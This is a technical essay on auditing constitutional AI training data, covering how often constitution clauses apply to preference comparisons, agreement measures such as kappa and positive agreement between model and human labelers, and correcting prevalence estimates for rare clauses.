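One reason for the small gains may be that a judge often reaches the same verdict under the wrong clause. For *C3AI* (2025), a project on writing and evaluating constitutions, researchers wrote 50 examples to test ten clauses. Llama-3-8B picked the intended answer 90.0% of the time under the matching clause and 77.1% of the time under a clause written for other questions. The researchers attribute the second figure mostly to clauses that also applied to questions they were not written for. The judge's general preferences could also explain it, and running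 the judge with no clause would help distinguish the two explanations. The matching clause raised the rate of intended answers by only about 13 percentage points over the other clauses, even on examples designed to show its effect.

### Better tags and whole lists of clauses

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) avoids some of the weaknesses of keyword tagging by having Llama-3.3-70B tag each prompt before considering any answer. The model assigns one of ten topics and records, among other things, whether the user wants to know how to do something. The iPhone prompt should be tagged as "illegal activity" and as a request for a method. It would then count as being about crime even if every answer were a refusal, as a prompt-level count requires. Eight written rules combine the prompt's tags with tags for each answer. For the iPhone prompt,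 one rule would class a refusal as justified, and another would class a useful answer as harmful. If no rule applies, the system abstains.

Allowing only one topic per prompt would still distort a count, since a request to forge a doctor's note has to go under either illegal activity or deception. Missing tags can also distort it. The model produced usable output for 192 of 200 prompts that people had also annotated, and all eight failures were harmful prompts about self-harm. If an auditor dropped such prompts, the clause on self-harm would seem less relevant than it is.

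Another safeguard is to make the labeler quote its evidence. *RLBFF* (2025) used a model to extract the principles behind written human feedback on pairs of answers. Early checks suggested the model often made principles up unless it had to cite supporting text. After adding this requirement and further filtering, the researchers kept an average of 1.27 principles per piece of feedback and accepted losing some correct ones. The same approach would make a count of relevant clauses more trustworthy but too low, and the undercount might be worse for some clauses than others.

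*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a single clause in advance by giving the model 8 to 15 clauses at once, drawn at random from a pool of 125. The model writes a draft, reasons about which clauses it could follow better, and revises if necessary. If all list lengths are equally likely, a given clause accompanies about 9% of the training prompts, compared with 0.8% if only one clause were drawn. A rarely relevant clause should therefore be paired with about eleven times as many prompts that it applies to. On clauses they had not seen in training, the resulting models beat ordinary system prompts in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. But these win rates measure how well answers follow the whole list, so a model could score well while overlooking a clause that rarely matters.

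The largest set of relevance labels may come from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). They had a model write short reflections on 51.4 million pretraining documents, citing the articles of a constitution that might be relevant to each. Counting the citations in their public data would give a coverage histogram for a full constitution, though for documents rather than prompts. The counts would need some correction, because the data includes every document that a classifier rated as harmful but only a sample of the others. Articles about harm would therefore look more relevant to the full collection than they are. The reflections also average just 53 tokens, which leaves little room to cite every article that applies.

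## Letting a model vote "not applicable" on each comparison

If a model must pick an answer under every clause, its votes don't show which clauses were irrelevant. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) have the model vote separately on every clause for each comparison, choosing the first answer, the second, or "not relevant". For each clause, the share of comparisons in which the model votes for either answer is a comparison-level activation rate.

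Findeis and colleagues measured the relevance rate as a by-product of trying to run constitutional AI backwards, starting from preference labels and inferring a short list of clauses that would explain them.

### From labels back to clauses

The task is to find the list of at most n clauses that maximises agreement, the share of labels that a language model reproduces when it judges the comparisons by that list. In one experiment, the researchers took human labels from AlpacaEval, a data set for ranking chat models, and reversed every label so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o matched about 27% of the reversed labels without any clauses. When given clauses inferred from 65 comparisons, it matched about 66% of the labels on 65 others.

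The method has five steps. First, a model reads each comparison and its label and proposes clauses that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". This produces many near-duplicates. Second, software groups similar clauses. Third, it picks one at random from each group.

In the fourth step, the test, a model reads the two answers along with several clauses and returns a separate vote for each clause. Software then compares the votes with the original labels and counts how many were correct, incorrect and not relevant. Suppose the politeness clause goes through ten comparisons. The model votes "not relevant" on three, and five of its other seven votes match the label. The clause's activation rate is 70%, and its accuracy where it applies is 71%.

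Putting several clauses into one request saves money, but a model's earlier votes may influence its later ones. Findeis and colleagues expected this to matter less for choices between two answers, and they considered the votes reliable enough for their data. An auditor would want to know whether a model that has just written "not relevant" twenty times is more likely to write it again. Shuffling the clauses and repeating the vote on a sample would help test this.

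The fifth step removes clauses that don't help to reproduce the labels and, by default, those relevant to less than 10% of the data. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, which would be three for the politeness clause, and keeps the top n.

Testing and filtering seem to account for much of the agreement. When Findeis and colleagues removed both steps, agreement fell on all the data sets they tried, and with reversed labels it was no better than chance. Because they removed the two steps together, the experiment does not show how much the 10% cut-off contributed.

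### What the 10% filter hides

Dropping rare clauses makes sense for a short summary. If a clause is relevant to 1% of the comparisons and is always correct there, it raises agreement by only half a percentage point over guessing. Findeis and colleagues tested a more widely relevant clause, which favours "overly lengthy" answers, on PRISM, a data set of conversations about values and controversial topics. It matched just 57.7% of the labels where it was relevant, but it was relevant to 96.9% of the comparisons, so by the same reasoning it would add about 7.5 points.

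The filter also removes clauses that apply to too few comparisons. Each candidate clause starts as an explanation of a single comparison, and many are probably too specific to be useful for others. In a sample of 65 comparisons, a clause must be relevant to at least seven to be kept.

An audit has the opposite aim, which is to find the rare clauses. The filter would remove a clause relevant to 9.9% of the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in the 2022 training data, or about 18,100 comparisons. It would also remove a clause that was often relevant but that the labels tended to contradict, which a developer would surely want to know about.

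Findeis and colleagues tested one clause on three data sets, using GPT-4o-mini as the voter each time, and the results show how much a clause's relevance depends on the data. The clause favours the answer that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information". The second data set, Chatbot Arena, comes from a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer.

| Data set | Comparisons | Clause relevant | Labels matched where relevant |
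|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 648 | 2.2% | 50.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 5,115 | 10.2% | 40.8% |
| PRISM | 7,490 | 46.2% | 58.0% |

On AlpacaEval, the clause was relevant to about 14 comparisons, so the filter would drop it. On Chatbot Arena, it would just pass the 10% cut-off but fail the other requirement, since most labels went against it. It could appear in the final list only on PRISM. The three lists would differ, and a reader could not tell whether a missing clause was rarely relevant or predicted the labels poorly.

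### Relevance, kappa and strength

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) turns the voting step into a toolkit for measuring the "personality" of language models, meaning traits such as politeness, wordiness or a tendency to refuse. Most of its experiments use a fixed list of 40 traits instead of inferring traits from the data. This is closer to auditing a constitution, because a constitution is also a fixed list and a trait that almost never comes up still gets a row in the results.

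The toolkit reports three numbers for each trait. The first is the activation rate, which the researchers call relevance:

relevance = votes for one of the two answers / all comparisons

Votes for both answers, votes for neither and failed votes count towards the total but not towards the top of the fraction.

The second number is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. Here it compares the model's votes on a trait with people's choices of the better answer, using only the comparisons where the trait is relevant:

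kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means people always chose the answer with more of the trait, 0 means their choices were unrelated to the trait, and −1 means they always chose the answer with less of it. The toolkit shuffles the answers before the model sees them, so chance agreement is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to twice the observed agreement minus 1.

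The usual kappa calculation estimates chance agreement from how often each labeler picks the first answer. This fails when a preference dataset always lists the preferred answer first, because the estimated chance agreement then equals the observed agreement and kappa is zero for every clause. Anyone auditing such a dataset should shuffle the pairs or set chance agreement to 0.5, as Findeis and colleagues did.

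The third number, strength, combines the other two:

strength = kappa × relevance

With chance agreement at 0.5, this equals correct votes minus incorrect votes, divided by the number of comparisons. It is therefore the same score that Inverse Constitutional AI uses to rank clauses, only expressed as a share of the data. A single score is convenient for ranking, but it can give very different clauses the same result. Here are two invented clauses, each tested on 10,000 comparisons:

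| | Rare clause | Common clause |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Comparisons where the clause is relevant | 800 | 9,000 |
| Labels that follow the clause | 640 | 4,725 |
| Labels that go against it | 160 | 4,275 |
| Strength | 0.048 | 0.045 |

The labels follow the rare clause four times out of five, but few comparisons involve it. A developer who wanted the model to learn it would need more prompts on its subject, or answers that differ more. The common clause is relevant to plenty of comparisons, but the labels hardly favour it, so more of the same data would help little. The developer should instead check the labels, because the judge may be misreading the clause or other clauses may favour the opposite answer. These two problems would look the same in an audit that reported only strength, so the audit has to report relevance and kappa separately.

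Real data contain similar pairs. These are some of the results for 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the voting model:

| The answer... | Relevance | Kappa | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| acknowledges its limitations or uncertainty more | 0.27 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer the question | 0.07 | −0.75 | −0.05 |
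| contains less harmful information | 0.06 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| is more offensive | 0.007 | 0.74 | 0.005 |

Refusing and admitting uncertainty have the same strength, but users rejected the refusal in about seven out of eight relevant comparisons, while their dislike of admitted uncertainty was mild and spread over almost four times as many comparisons. Offensiveness was relevant to only 70 comparisons, and users chose the more offensive answer in about 61 of them. Findeis and colleagues use offensiveness to argue for ranking by strength, because ranking by kappa alone would put it first, ahead of formatting, which was relevant to 7,082 comparisons. Ranking by strength is reasonable for describing what Chatbot Arena users like in general, but someone checking whether training on the data would make a model offensive would want to see those 70 comparisons.

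The 10% filter would have been especially damaging here, because 14 of the 40 traits were relevant to fewer than 10% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons in the published figures. Those 14 include five of the six traits that the researchers class under safety and harm. The sixth, whether an answer includes more ethical considerations, was relevant to 19% of comparisons.

### Turning the vote on a given constitution

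An audit of a constitution would keep only the fourth step of the inverse method. The clauses already exist, so they don't need to be generated or grouped, and the filter must be removed. Feedback Forensics accepts a user's own list of traits, and most constitution clauses already have a suitable form, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The cost is modest. Findeis and colleagues report a cost of slightly under $150 for all the new annotations in the latest version of their paper.

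Kappa would then measure agreement between the votes on a clause and the AI feedback labels. Since the 2022 procedure draws clauses at random, most of those labels would come from other clauses. Kappa would show whether the data as a whole push the preference model towards the clause, but not whether the clause caused this, since the judge may have preferred respectful answers anyway. A developer would also have to turn the judge's probabilities into plain choices, so a 51/49 label would count as much as a 95/5 one.

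The wording of the voting instructions affects the rates too. The model may answer "None" if a clause does not apply to the two answers. It may answer "Both" only if the clause is a yes-or-no matter and both answers satisfy it. Otherwise it has to choose one, even if it is unsure. This probably inflates the rates of clauses that ask for the "most" or "least" of something, because two answers nearly always differ a little. For example, wordiness was relevant to 96% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. But "is more concise", roughly the opposite, was relevant to only 47%, perhaps because the model counted a shorter answer as more concise only if it covered the same content. The rates are best read with caution. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, whether a trait applied was harder to settle than which answer had more of it.

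Yes-or-no clauses have a different difficulty. If two answers both decline to give medical advice, "Both" is the right vote under a clause against such advice, and the comparison does not count as relevant. For two answers to a question about chess, "None" seems right, but "Both" is also defensible, since neither answer contains medical advice. If both answers recommend a drug, no option quite fits. An auditor should store "Both" and "None" separately, because many "Both" votes may mean that the answers are too alike. The number of "None" votes is not a dependable count of prompts unrelated to the clause, so it would be safer to count those by asking a separate question about each prompt alone.

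Because ties count as irrelevant, the rate depends on the sampled answers as well as the prompts. Suppose 10% of prompts ask for medical advice, and the clause is relevant whenever exactly one of the two answers gives it. If a single model writes both answers independently and gives advice with probability p, the chance that exactly one answer gives advice is 2p(1 − p).

| Source of the two answers | Exactly one gives advice | Activation rate of the clause |
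|---|---|---|
| One model that advises 50% of the time | 50% | 5% |
| One model that advises 10% of the time | 18% | 1.8% |
| One model that advises 1% of the time | 2% | 0.2% |
| Two models that advise 90% and 10% of the time | 82% | 8.2% |

The prompts are the same in every row, yet the highest rate is about forty times the lowest. The rate would also be low if the model always gave medical advice. In that case, adding medical prompts would hardly help, and the developer would need some answers in which a model declines to give advice. An audit should name the models that wrote the answers and report both the prompt-level and comparison-level rates. If it compares two constitutions, it should use the same answer pairs for both.

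### Features in place of clauses

A list of clauses can only reveal differences that someone thought to include. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the answers and identifies how they tend to differ.

Their method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 components called features, using about four for each comparison. The sign of a feature shows which answer has more of it. A language model reads five comparisons in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, such as in their use of emojis. To check the description, another model applies it to 300 more comparisons, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results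 correlate with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this check. A regression then estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

The features that distinguish answers in two data sets, PRISM and Community Alignment, suggest that sampling matters in practice. People in both received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which wrote four per prompt under an instruction to express diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they mention the environment. Movva and colleagues think the sampling is the likely reason. This is not a controlled experiment, because the people and their prompts also differed,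 but a clause on refusals would probably apply to more comparisons in PRISM.

The settings fix the average frequency of the features, as they did for Li and colleagues' safety rules. With about four of the 32 features active at a time, the average is 12.5%. Individual frequencies vary, from 4% for giving substantive information about abortion in PRISM to 45% for headings, lists and bold text in Chatbot Arena. But the features compete for those four places, so each frequency depends partly on what else is in the data and can't simply be read as an activation rate.

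Refusals in Chatbot Arena allow a rough check. The refusal feature was active in 16% of the comparisons that Movva and colleagues analysed, but a language model they used to look for explicit refusals found one in only 8.8% of the comparisons, counting either answer. The feature presumably also responds to evasive or cautious answers, so its frequency includes weaker cases as well as the strongest ones, which its short description fits.

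Features also do not match clauses one to one. Several clauses about harm might share one refusal feature, and a clause on medical advice might have none of its own. If no comparison involves a clause, the autoencoder cannot learn a feature for it, so the clause is missing from the results, whereas voting would give it a rate of zero. Using more features helps somewhat. On Community Alignment, increasing the number of features from the default of 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct features with reliable descriptions from 24 to 72, but a larger share of the 128 were redundant.

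The method also leaves out the prompts, because including them did not improve its predictions of people's choices. An auditor would still need them, as a result from the Community Alignment data set shows. A feature for emphasising sustainability was active in 13% of comparisons and lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The annotators leaned to the centre and left politically, so hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, and people apparently disliked having it brought up. Counting comparisons would make a clause in favour of sustainability look well covered, but a preference model trained on these labels would mostly learn to penalise the subject, and might do so on prompts where it is relevant.

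Features are most useful to an audit for finding what a constitution omits. If responses often differ in a way that no clause covers, a model trained on the labels may learn a preference that nobody chose. In Chatbot Arena, the feature with the largest effect was a dislike of refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest and trained a preference model on the result. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% without the change and 25% for guessing.

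Features do not replace the vote, however, because each autoencoder learns its own. To compare preferences across five data sets, Movva and colleagues used a fixed list of 12 features and had a language model vote on 10,000 comparisons from each data set, with zero meaning "not relevant". They left out any feature that occurred in less than 5% of a data set. An auditor using this procedure would have to include those rare cases.

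## How far language models agree that a clause applies

A clause's activation rate may depend on which model votes on whether the clause applies. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models gave the same verdict on whether a clause applied in 82.8% of cases. For a clause that rarely applies, two labelers could agree just as often by each marking a few cases as relevant at random.

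### Six models voting on the same clauses

The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. Each inferred clauses from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, as in Inverse Constitutional AI. The researchers then sampled ten clauses from each model and had all six models vote on them. The models could again mark a clause as not applicable.

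Clifford and colleagues calculated how often two models agreed on whether a clause applied. For clauses that both models marked as relevant, they also checked whether the models chose the same answer. They ran the same model repeatedly on the same clauses to see how much of the disagreement was noise.

| | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, original clauses | 82.8% | 72.2% |
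| Different models, rewritten clauses | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| Same model, repeated runs | 87.0% | 80.5% |

For the original clauses, agreement on the favoured answer averages 72.2% across the 15 pairs of models in the paper's table. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 73.0%, which is the figure for the rewritten clauses.

A single model disagreed with itself about relevance in 13% of repeated votes, even with its temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Different models disagreed in 17.2% of cases. Differences between models therefore seem to add only about four percentage points to the disagreement on relevance, but about eight points to the disagreement on which answer a clause favours.

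The procedure that produces the rewritten clauses tests each candidate on up to 100 comparisons and drops those that almost never apply or that barely match the labels. If a clause does slightly better than that, a model rewrites it using examples where the clause matched the label and examples where it didn't. The surviving clauses apply more often, with the average activation rate on the test data rising from about 17% to about 50%.

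Agreement on relevance nevertheless fell by about two points. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the rewritten clauses are less ambiguous but more complex, and that the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, struggled with them. Agreement fell from 81.1% to 77.4% in pairs that include this model and from 83.7% to 82.7% in the other pairs. The voting prompt probably lowered agreement further. Some rewritten clauses have exceptions, such as "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format", but the voting prompt included only the two answers and not the user's message, so the models had to guess whether the exception applied.

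Two models can also agree more easily about a clause that rarely applies, such as one on hashtags, because both can vote "not applicable" nearly every time. They have far more opportunities to disagree about a clause that is relevant to half of the comparisons.

### What 83% agreement is worth

Raw agreement on a rare clause mostly measures how rare the clause is. If two labelers each mark 10% of comparisons as relevant at random, they will agree that the clause applies to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of comparisons and that it doesn't apply to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, for a total agreement of 82%. If they each mark only 1% at random, they will agree on 98%.

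Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Another option is positive agreement, which ignores the comparisons that neither labeler marked:

positive agreement = 2 × items both marked / (items A marked + items B marked)

Here are three invented pairs of labelers, each with 1,000 comparisons:

| | Both mark | Only one marks | Raw agreement | Positive agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
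| Each marks 100 at random | 10 | 180 | 82% | 10% | 0 |
| Each marks 100, with 60 in common | 60 | 80 | 92% | 60% | 0.56 |
| Each marks 10, with none in common | 0 | 20 | 98% | 0% | −0.01 |

The labelers in the last row agree on 98% of the comparisons without agreeing on a single relevant one.

Clifford and colleagues report neither kappa nor positive agreement for relevance, and their activation rates allow only a rough estimate of kappa. If every original clause were relevant to 17% of comparisons, chance agreement would be about 72% and kappa about 0.38. But the rates vary widely, which raises average chance agreement. For example, one clause at 1% and another at 33% also average 17%, but their chance agreement averages 77%. With the spread the paper reports, average chance agreement is about 83%, as high as the agreement the researchers observed.

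| Rough estimates | Original clauses | Rewritten clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation rate | 17% | 50% |
| Observed agreement on relevance | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Kappa if all clauses had the average rate | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Kappa allowing for the spread of rates | about 0 | 0.31 |

The estimate of zero is too rough to show that the models were guessing. It combines activation rates for the 30 clauses that each run selected for its constitution with agreement figures for a random sample of clauses, and it assumes that both models mark a clause equally often. It can't be refined model by model, because the test results seem to list the activation rates against the wrong models. Kappa for the original clauses could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 0.4, and narrowing that range would require the individual votes. Both estimates are higher for the rewritten clauses, so agreement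 beyond chance may well have improved while raw agreement fell.

### Low kappa for rare labels

Some researchers consider kappa too harsh on rare labels. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two models checked tens of thousands of answers for a fault that occurred in about 5% of them. The models agreed on 97% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.60, which the paper attributes to the fault's rarity. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian data set for testing models against professional codes of ethics, a single label accounts for 98.2% of the human ratings on one scale. Kappa is zero on that scale, although every pair of raters agreed on at least 94.9% of items.

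A kappa this low may be misleading, because kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners gave a yes or no verdict on fitness for breeding for each of 60 eyes. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but 52 of those verdicts were "yes" and only one was "no", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the data to have 27 agreed "yes" verdicts and 26 agreed "no" verdicts, kappa rose to 0.77 with the same raw agreement.

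The low kappa does not show how well the examiners agreed on "yes". But they agreed on only one "no" and disagreed on seven eyes, so their positive agreement on "no" was 22%. The low kappa is therefore a fair warning to anyone counting "no" verdicts, or counting the comparisons to which a rare clause is relevant. In the example with the 5% fault, the figures imply a positive agreement of roughly 60 to 70%, so about a third of the cases marked by one model were not marked by the other.

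Alternatives to kappa aren't necessarily better for this purpose. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that the AC1 measure stays close to raw agreement when nearly all the agreement is on one label. Two labelers who each marked 10% of comparisons at random would score 0.78 on AC1. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* makes a fairer criticism of kappa, which is that it is calculated as if labelers always guessed. Positive agreement doesn't make that assumption, so an auditor could report it next to kappa, along with the number of items each labeler marked.

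### Models compared with people

Findeis and colleagues compared models' votes with human labels in an appendix to *Feedback Forensics*. Two of the researchers labelled 101 Chatbot Arena comparisons for ten traits without seeing the models' votes. They first decided whether a trait was relevant and, if so, which answer had more of it.

The two people agreed on relevance 82% of the time, but their average kappa was only 0.34. When both found a trait relevant, they chose the same answer 88% of the time. The table shows some of the relevance results. Its last column compares a single vote by Gemini 2.5 Flash with the two people's combined labels.

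| The answer... | Agreement between people | Kappa between people | Agreement of Gemini with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuses to answer the question | 98% | 0.74 | 97% |
| is more factually correct | 90% | 0.61 | 82% |
| ends with a follow-up question | 90% | 0.25 | 91% |
| is more concise | 68% | 0.23 | 59% |
| makes more confident statements | 79% | 0.10 | 67% |
| is more polite | 78% | 0.09 | 74% |

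A refusal is usually obvious, but politeness is a matter of degree. A clause that asks for the "most respectful" answer is probably more like politeness, so people may find its relevance just as hard to judge. Factual correctness and follow-up questions have the same raw agreement but very different kappas. The figures for follow-up questions imply that each person marked only about seven comparisons, so changing a few labels could have changed that kappa a lot.

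Gemini's relevance labels matched the combined human labels 80% of the time on average, almost as often as the two people agreed with each other. This is encouraging for replacing a second human labeler with a model, but it doesn't show that the resulting activation rates are accurate, because the two people agreed only modestly more than chance. The combined labels were also lenient, since they counted a trait as relevant even if only one person had marked it.

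Newer models were better at choosing between answers than at judging relevance. With repeated voting, agreement with people about the favoured answer was 88% for GPT-4o-mini and 94 to 95% for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement on relevance was 71% for GPT-4o-mini and about 80% for the newer models. A stronger model may not raise agreement on relevance much further unless people first agree on what counts as relevant.

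### Why labelers disagree

Some clauses are so vague that it is unclear when they apply. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) reworded 56 clauses from Claude's constitution as requirements on a single answer. Five open models then judged whether answers from 1,000 real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the clauses, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. Requiring unanimity is strict, since five judges who each erred at random 10% of the time would disagree in 41% of cases. But for the clauses on universal equality and on desiring only humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations.

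Judges may disagree partly because some clauses are irrelevant to the answer. If an answer explains how to format a spreadsheet, for example, a judge has to decide whether not violating a clause about humanity's benefit counts as complying with it.

For the five clauses with the most disagreement, He and colleagues tried 12 instructions based on legal methods of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. These generally reduced disagreement, though many instructions had an effect on some clauses and only a few on others. Without instructions, most models tended to read clauses broadly, which would probably raise activation rates.

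Labelers may also understand a clause the same way but set different thresholds for applying it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, using OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how the company's models should behave. They gave the whole document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked whether each of 5,000 answers complied. They deliberately used prompts that set values against each other, so these cases were harder than most.

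Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as violations or unclear cases, o3 flagged 35.5%, and Gemini flagged 36.5%. Even if Claude and o3 had ranked the answers identically from best to worst, this difference in strictness would have made them disagree on 12.6% of the answers, but they disagreed on 32.5%. Agreement between pairs ranged from 68% to 77%, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two labelers, was 0.42. This kappa is at least as high as the estimates for Clifford and colleagues' original clauses, even though the raw agreement is lower, because chance agreement is only about 50% when labelers flag between a third and a half of the items.

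Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations, not oversights. In one case, a user asked how a bank assesses loans, and the answer gave a simplified example for educational purposes. o3 applied the Model Spec's section on regulated advice and objected that the answer had no disclaimer. Claude treated the answer as educational and found no violation. The researchers had asked about compliance, but the two models in effect disagreed about whether a clause was relevant.

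Clearer instructions can help with both vagueness and thresholds. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco's AI security division replaced paragraph-long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with detailed documents that include exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document is over 300 lines long. On real ChatGPT conversations, disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 about harassing intent fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations.

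This is a 57-fold reduction, but some of it may come from the same arithmetic that makes raw agreement misleading. The detailed definitions exclude many cases, such as fiction without a real target, so the models may have flagged fewer conversations, leaving fewer possible disagreements. Positive agreement would show how much of the improvement remains after accounting for this. Among frontier models, most of the remaining disagreements that the researchers checked were ambiguous cases in which the models applied different provisions of the same document.

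The wording of the voting prompt can also shift the activation rates. Clifford and colleagues told the models to be decisive and to answer "None" only if a rule "truly cannot apply to either text". A prompt that made "None" the default in doubtful cases would presumably give lower rates. An auditor could check for this by repeating some of the votes with different wording. Adding another labeler with the same prompt would not expose the problem, since both labelers would probably shift in the same direction.

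A second labeler is more useful for catching the habits of a particular model. In 93% of the disagreements between GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus in Berlin and Swanda's tests, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not. Nano often reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions. In an audit, a weak labeler like this might mark a clause on medical advice as relevant whenever a doctor appears in a story.

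Repeated votes by the same model should reduce random variation, but the gains can be small. When Findeis and colleagues counted a trait as relevant only if Gemini judged it relevant in every one of several votes, average agreement with people on relevance stayed at 80%. Agreement rose from 67% to 82% for confident statements but fell from 59% to 42% for conciseness. A majority vote might have worked better for conciseness, because requiring unanimity tends to mark traits as relevant less often.

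The rule for combining labelers' judgments can greatly change a count. Zhang and colleagues counted the prompts to which all five OpenAI models they tested gave problematic answers. Among the prompts on which those models differed most, the share was 9.7% when a majority of the evaluators had to object to each answer and 49.4% when one objection was enough. If labelers disagree because a clause has two reasonable readings, the auditor can't use any such rule to determine which reading the constitution's writers intended.

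### When models agree and are wrong

Agreement among several models would be strong evidence if they made their mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation:

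effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives an even lower estimate for its panel of nine. Choosing models from different companies helps somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors. It also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, and Hossain and colleagues found particularly strong dependence among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies. Upgrading both labelers may therefore improve each one but make their agreement less informative.

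Models also seem likely to share errors when judging whether a constitution's clause is relevant, though these papers did not test that. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human labels, possibly because the human raters followed unwritten conventions. Similarly, every model might take the public constitution's disability clause to be about respect, while the people who voted for it mainly had accessibility in mind. The models could then agree perfectly on the clause's activation rate, but they would be measuring how often respect is relevant instead of accessibility.

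To detect such errors, an auditor needs comparisons whose correct labels people have settled, and ordinary human labelling may not be enough. Berlin and Swanda had people and models apply the same detailed definitions to a set of harmful requests. For non-violent crime, three people failed to agree unanimously in 30.1% of cases, compared with 8.4% for three models. The people often put a conversation into one category without checking whether others also applied. In an audit, this habit would lower the activation rates of overlapping clauses. It would be safer to have people judge each clause separately, discuss the cases on which they differ, and write down the reading they settle on. The auditor could also use these labels to estimate the model's error rates and correct the count.

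## Estimating the rate of a rare clause from imperfect labels

A labeler that is right 98% of the time can still badly overstate how often a rare clause is relevant. When nearly all prompts are irrelevant to a clause, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are relevant prompts. An auditor can correct the estimate mathematically, but for rare clauses, changing which prompts people read usually works better.

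### A constructed audit

Suppose an auditor draws 2,000 prompts at random from a training set. A model then decides whether each prompt raises the public constitution's clause on accessibility for people with disabilities. All the figures in this audit are invented. The clause is truly relevant to 0.5% of prompts, or 10 of the 2,000. The model has a sensitivity of 0.90, so it flags 90% of the relevant prompts, and a specificity of 0.98, so it correctly leaves 98% of the irrelevant ones unflagged. On average, the counts are:

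| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 39.8 | 48.8 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 1,950.2 | 1,951.2 |
| Total | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |

The model's labels give a rate of 48.8 / 2,000 = 2.44%, almost five times the true rate. Only 9 of the roughly 49 flagged prompts, or about 18%, are relevant. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls this share the positive predictive value. Higher sensitivity would make the estimate slightly worse, because flagging all 10 relevant prompts would raise it to 2.49%.

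The error matters for planning. If each of 182,831 comparisons uses one of 75 clauses drawn at random, a developer who relied on the 2.44% estimate would expect about 59 matched comparisons for this clause. The true rate gives about 12, or fewer if the two answers often agree on accessibility.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the auditor knows the model's error rates, the true rate follows from the reported one. Flags come from relevant prompts that the model catches and irrelevant prompts that it wrongly flags:

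reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

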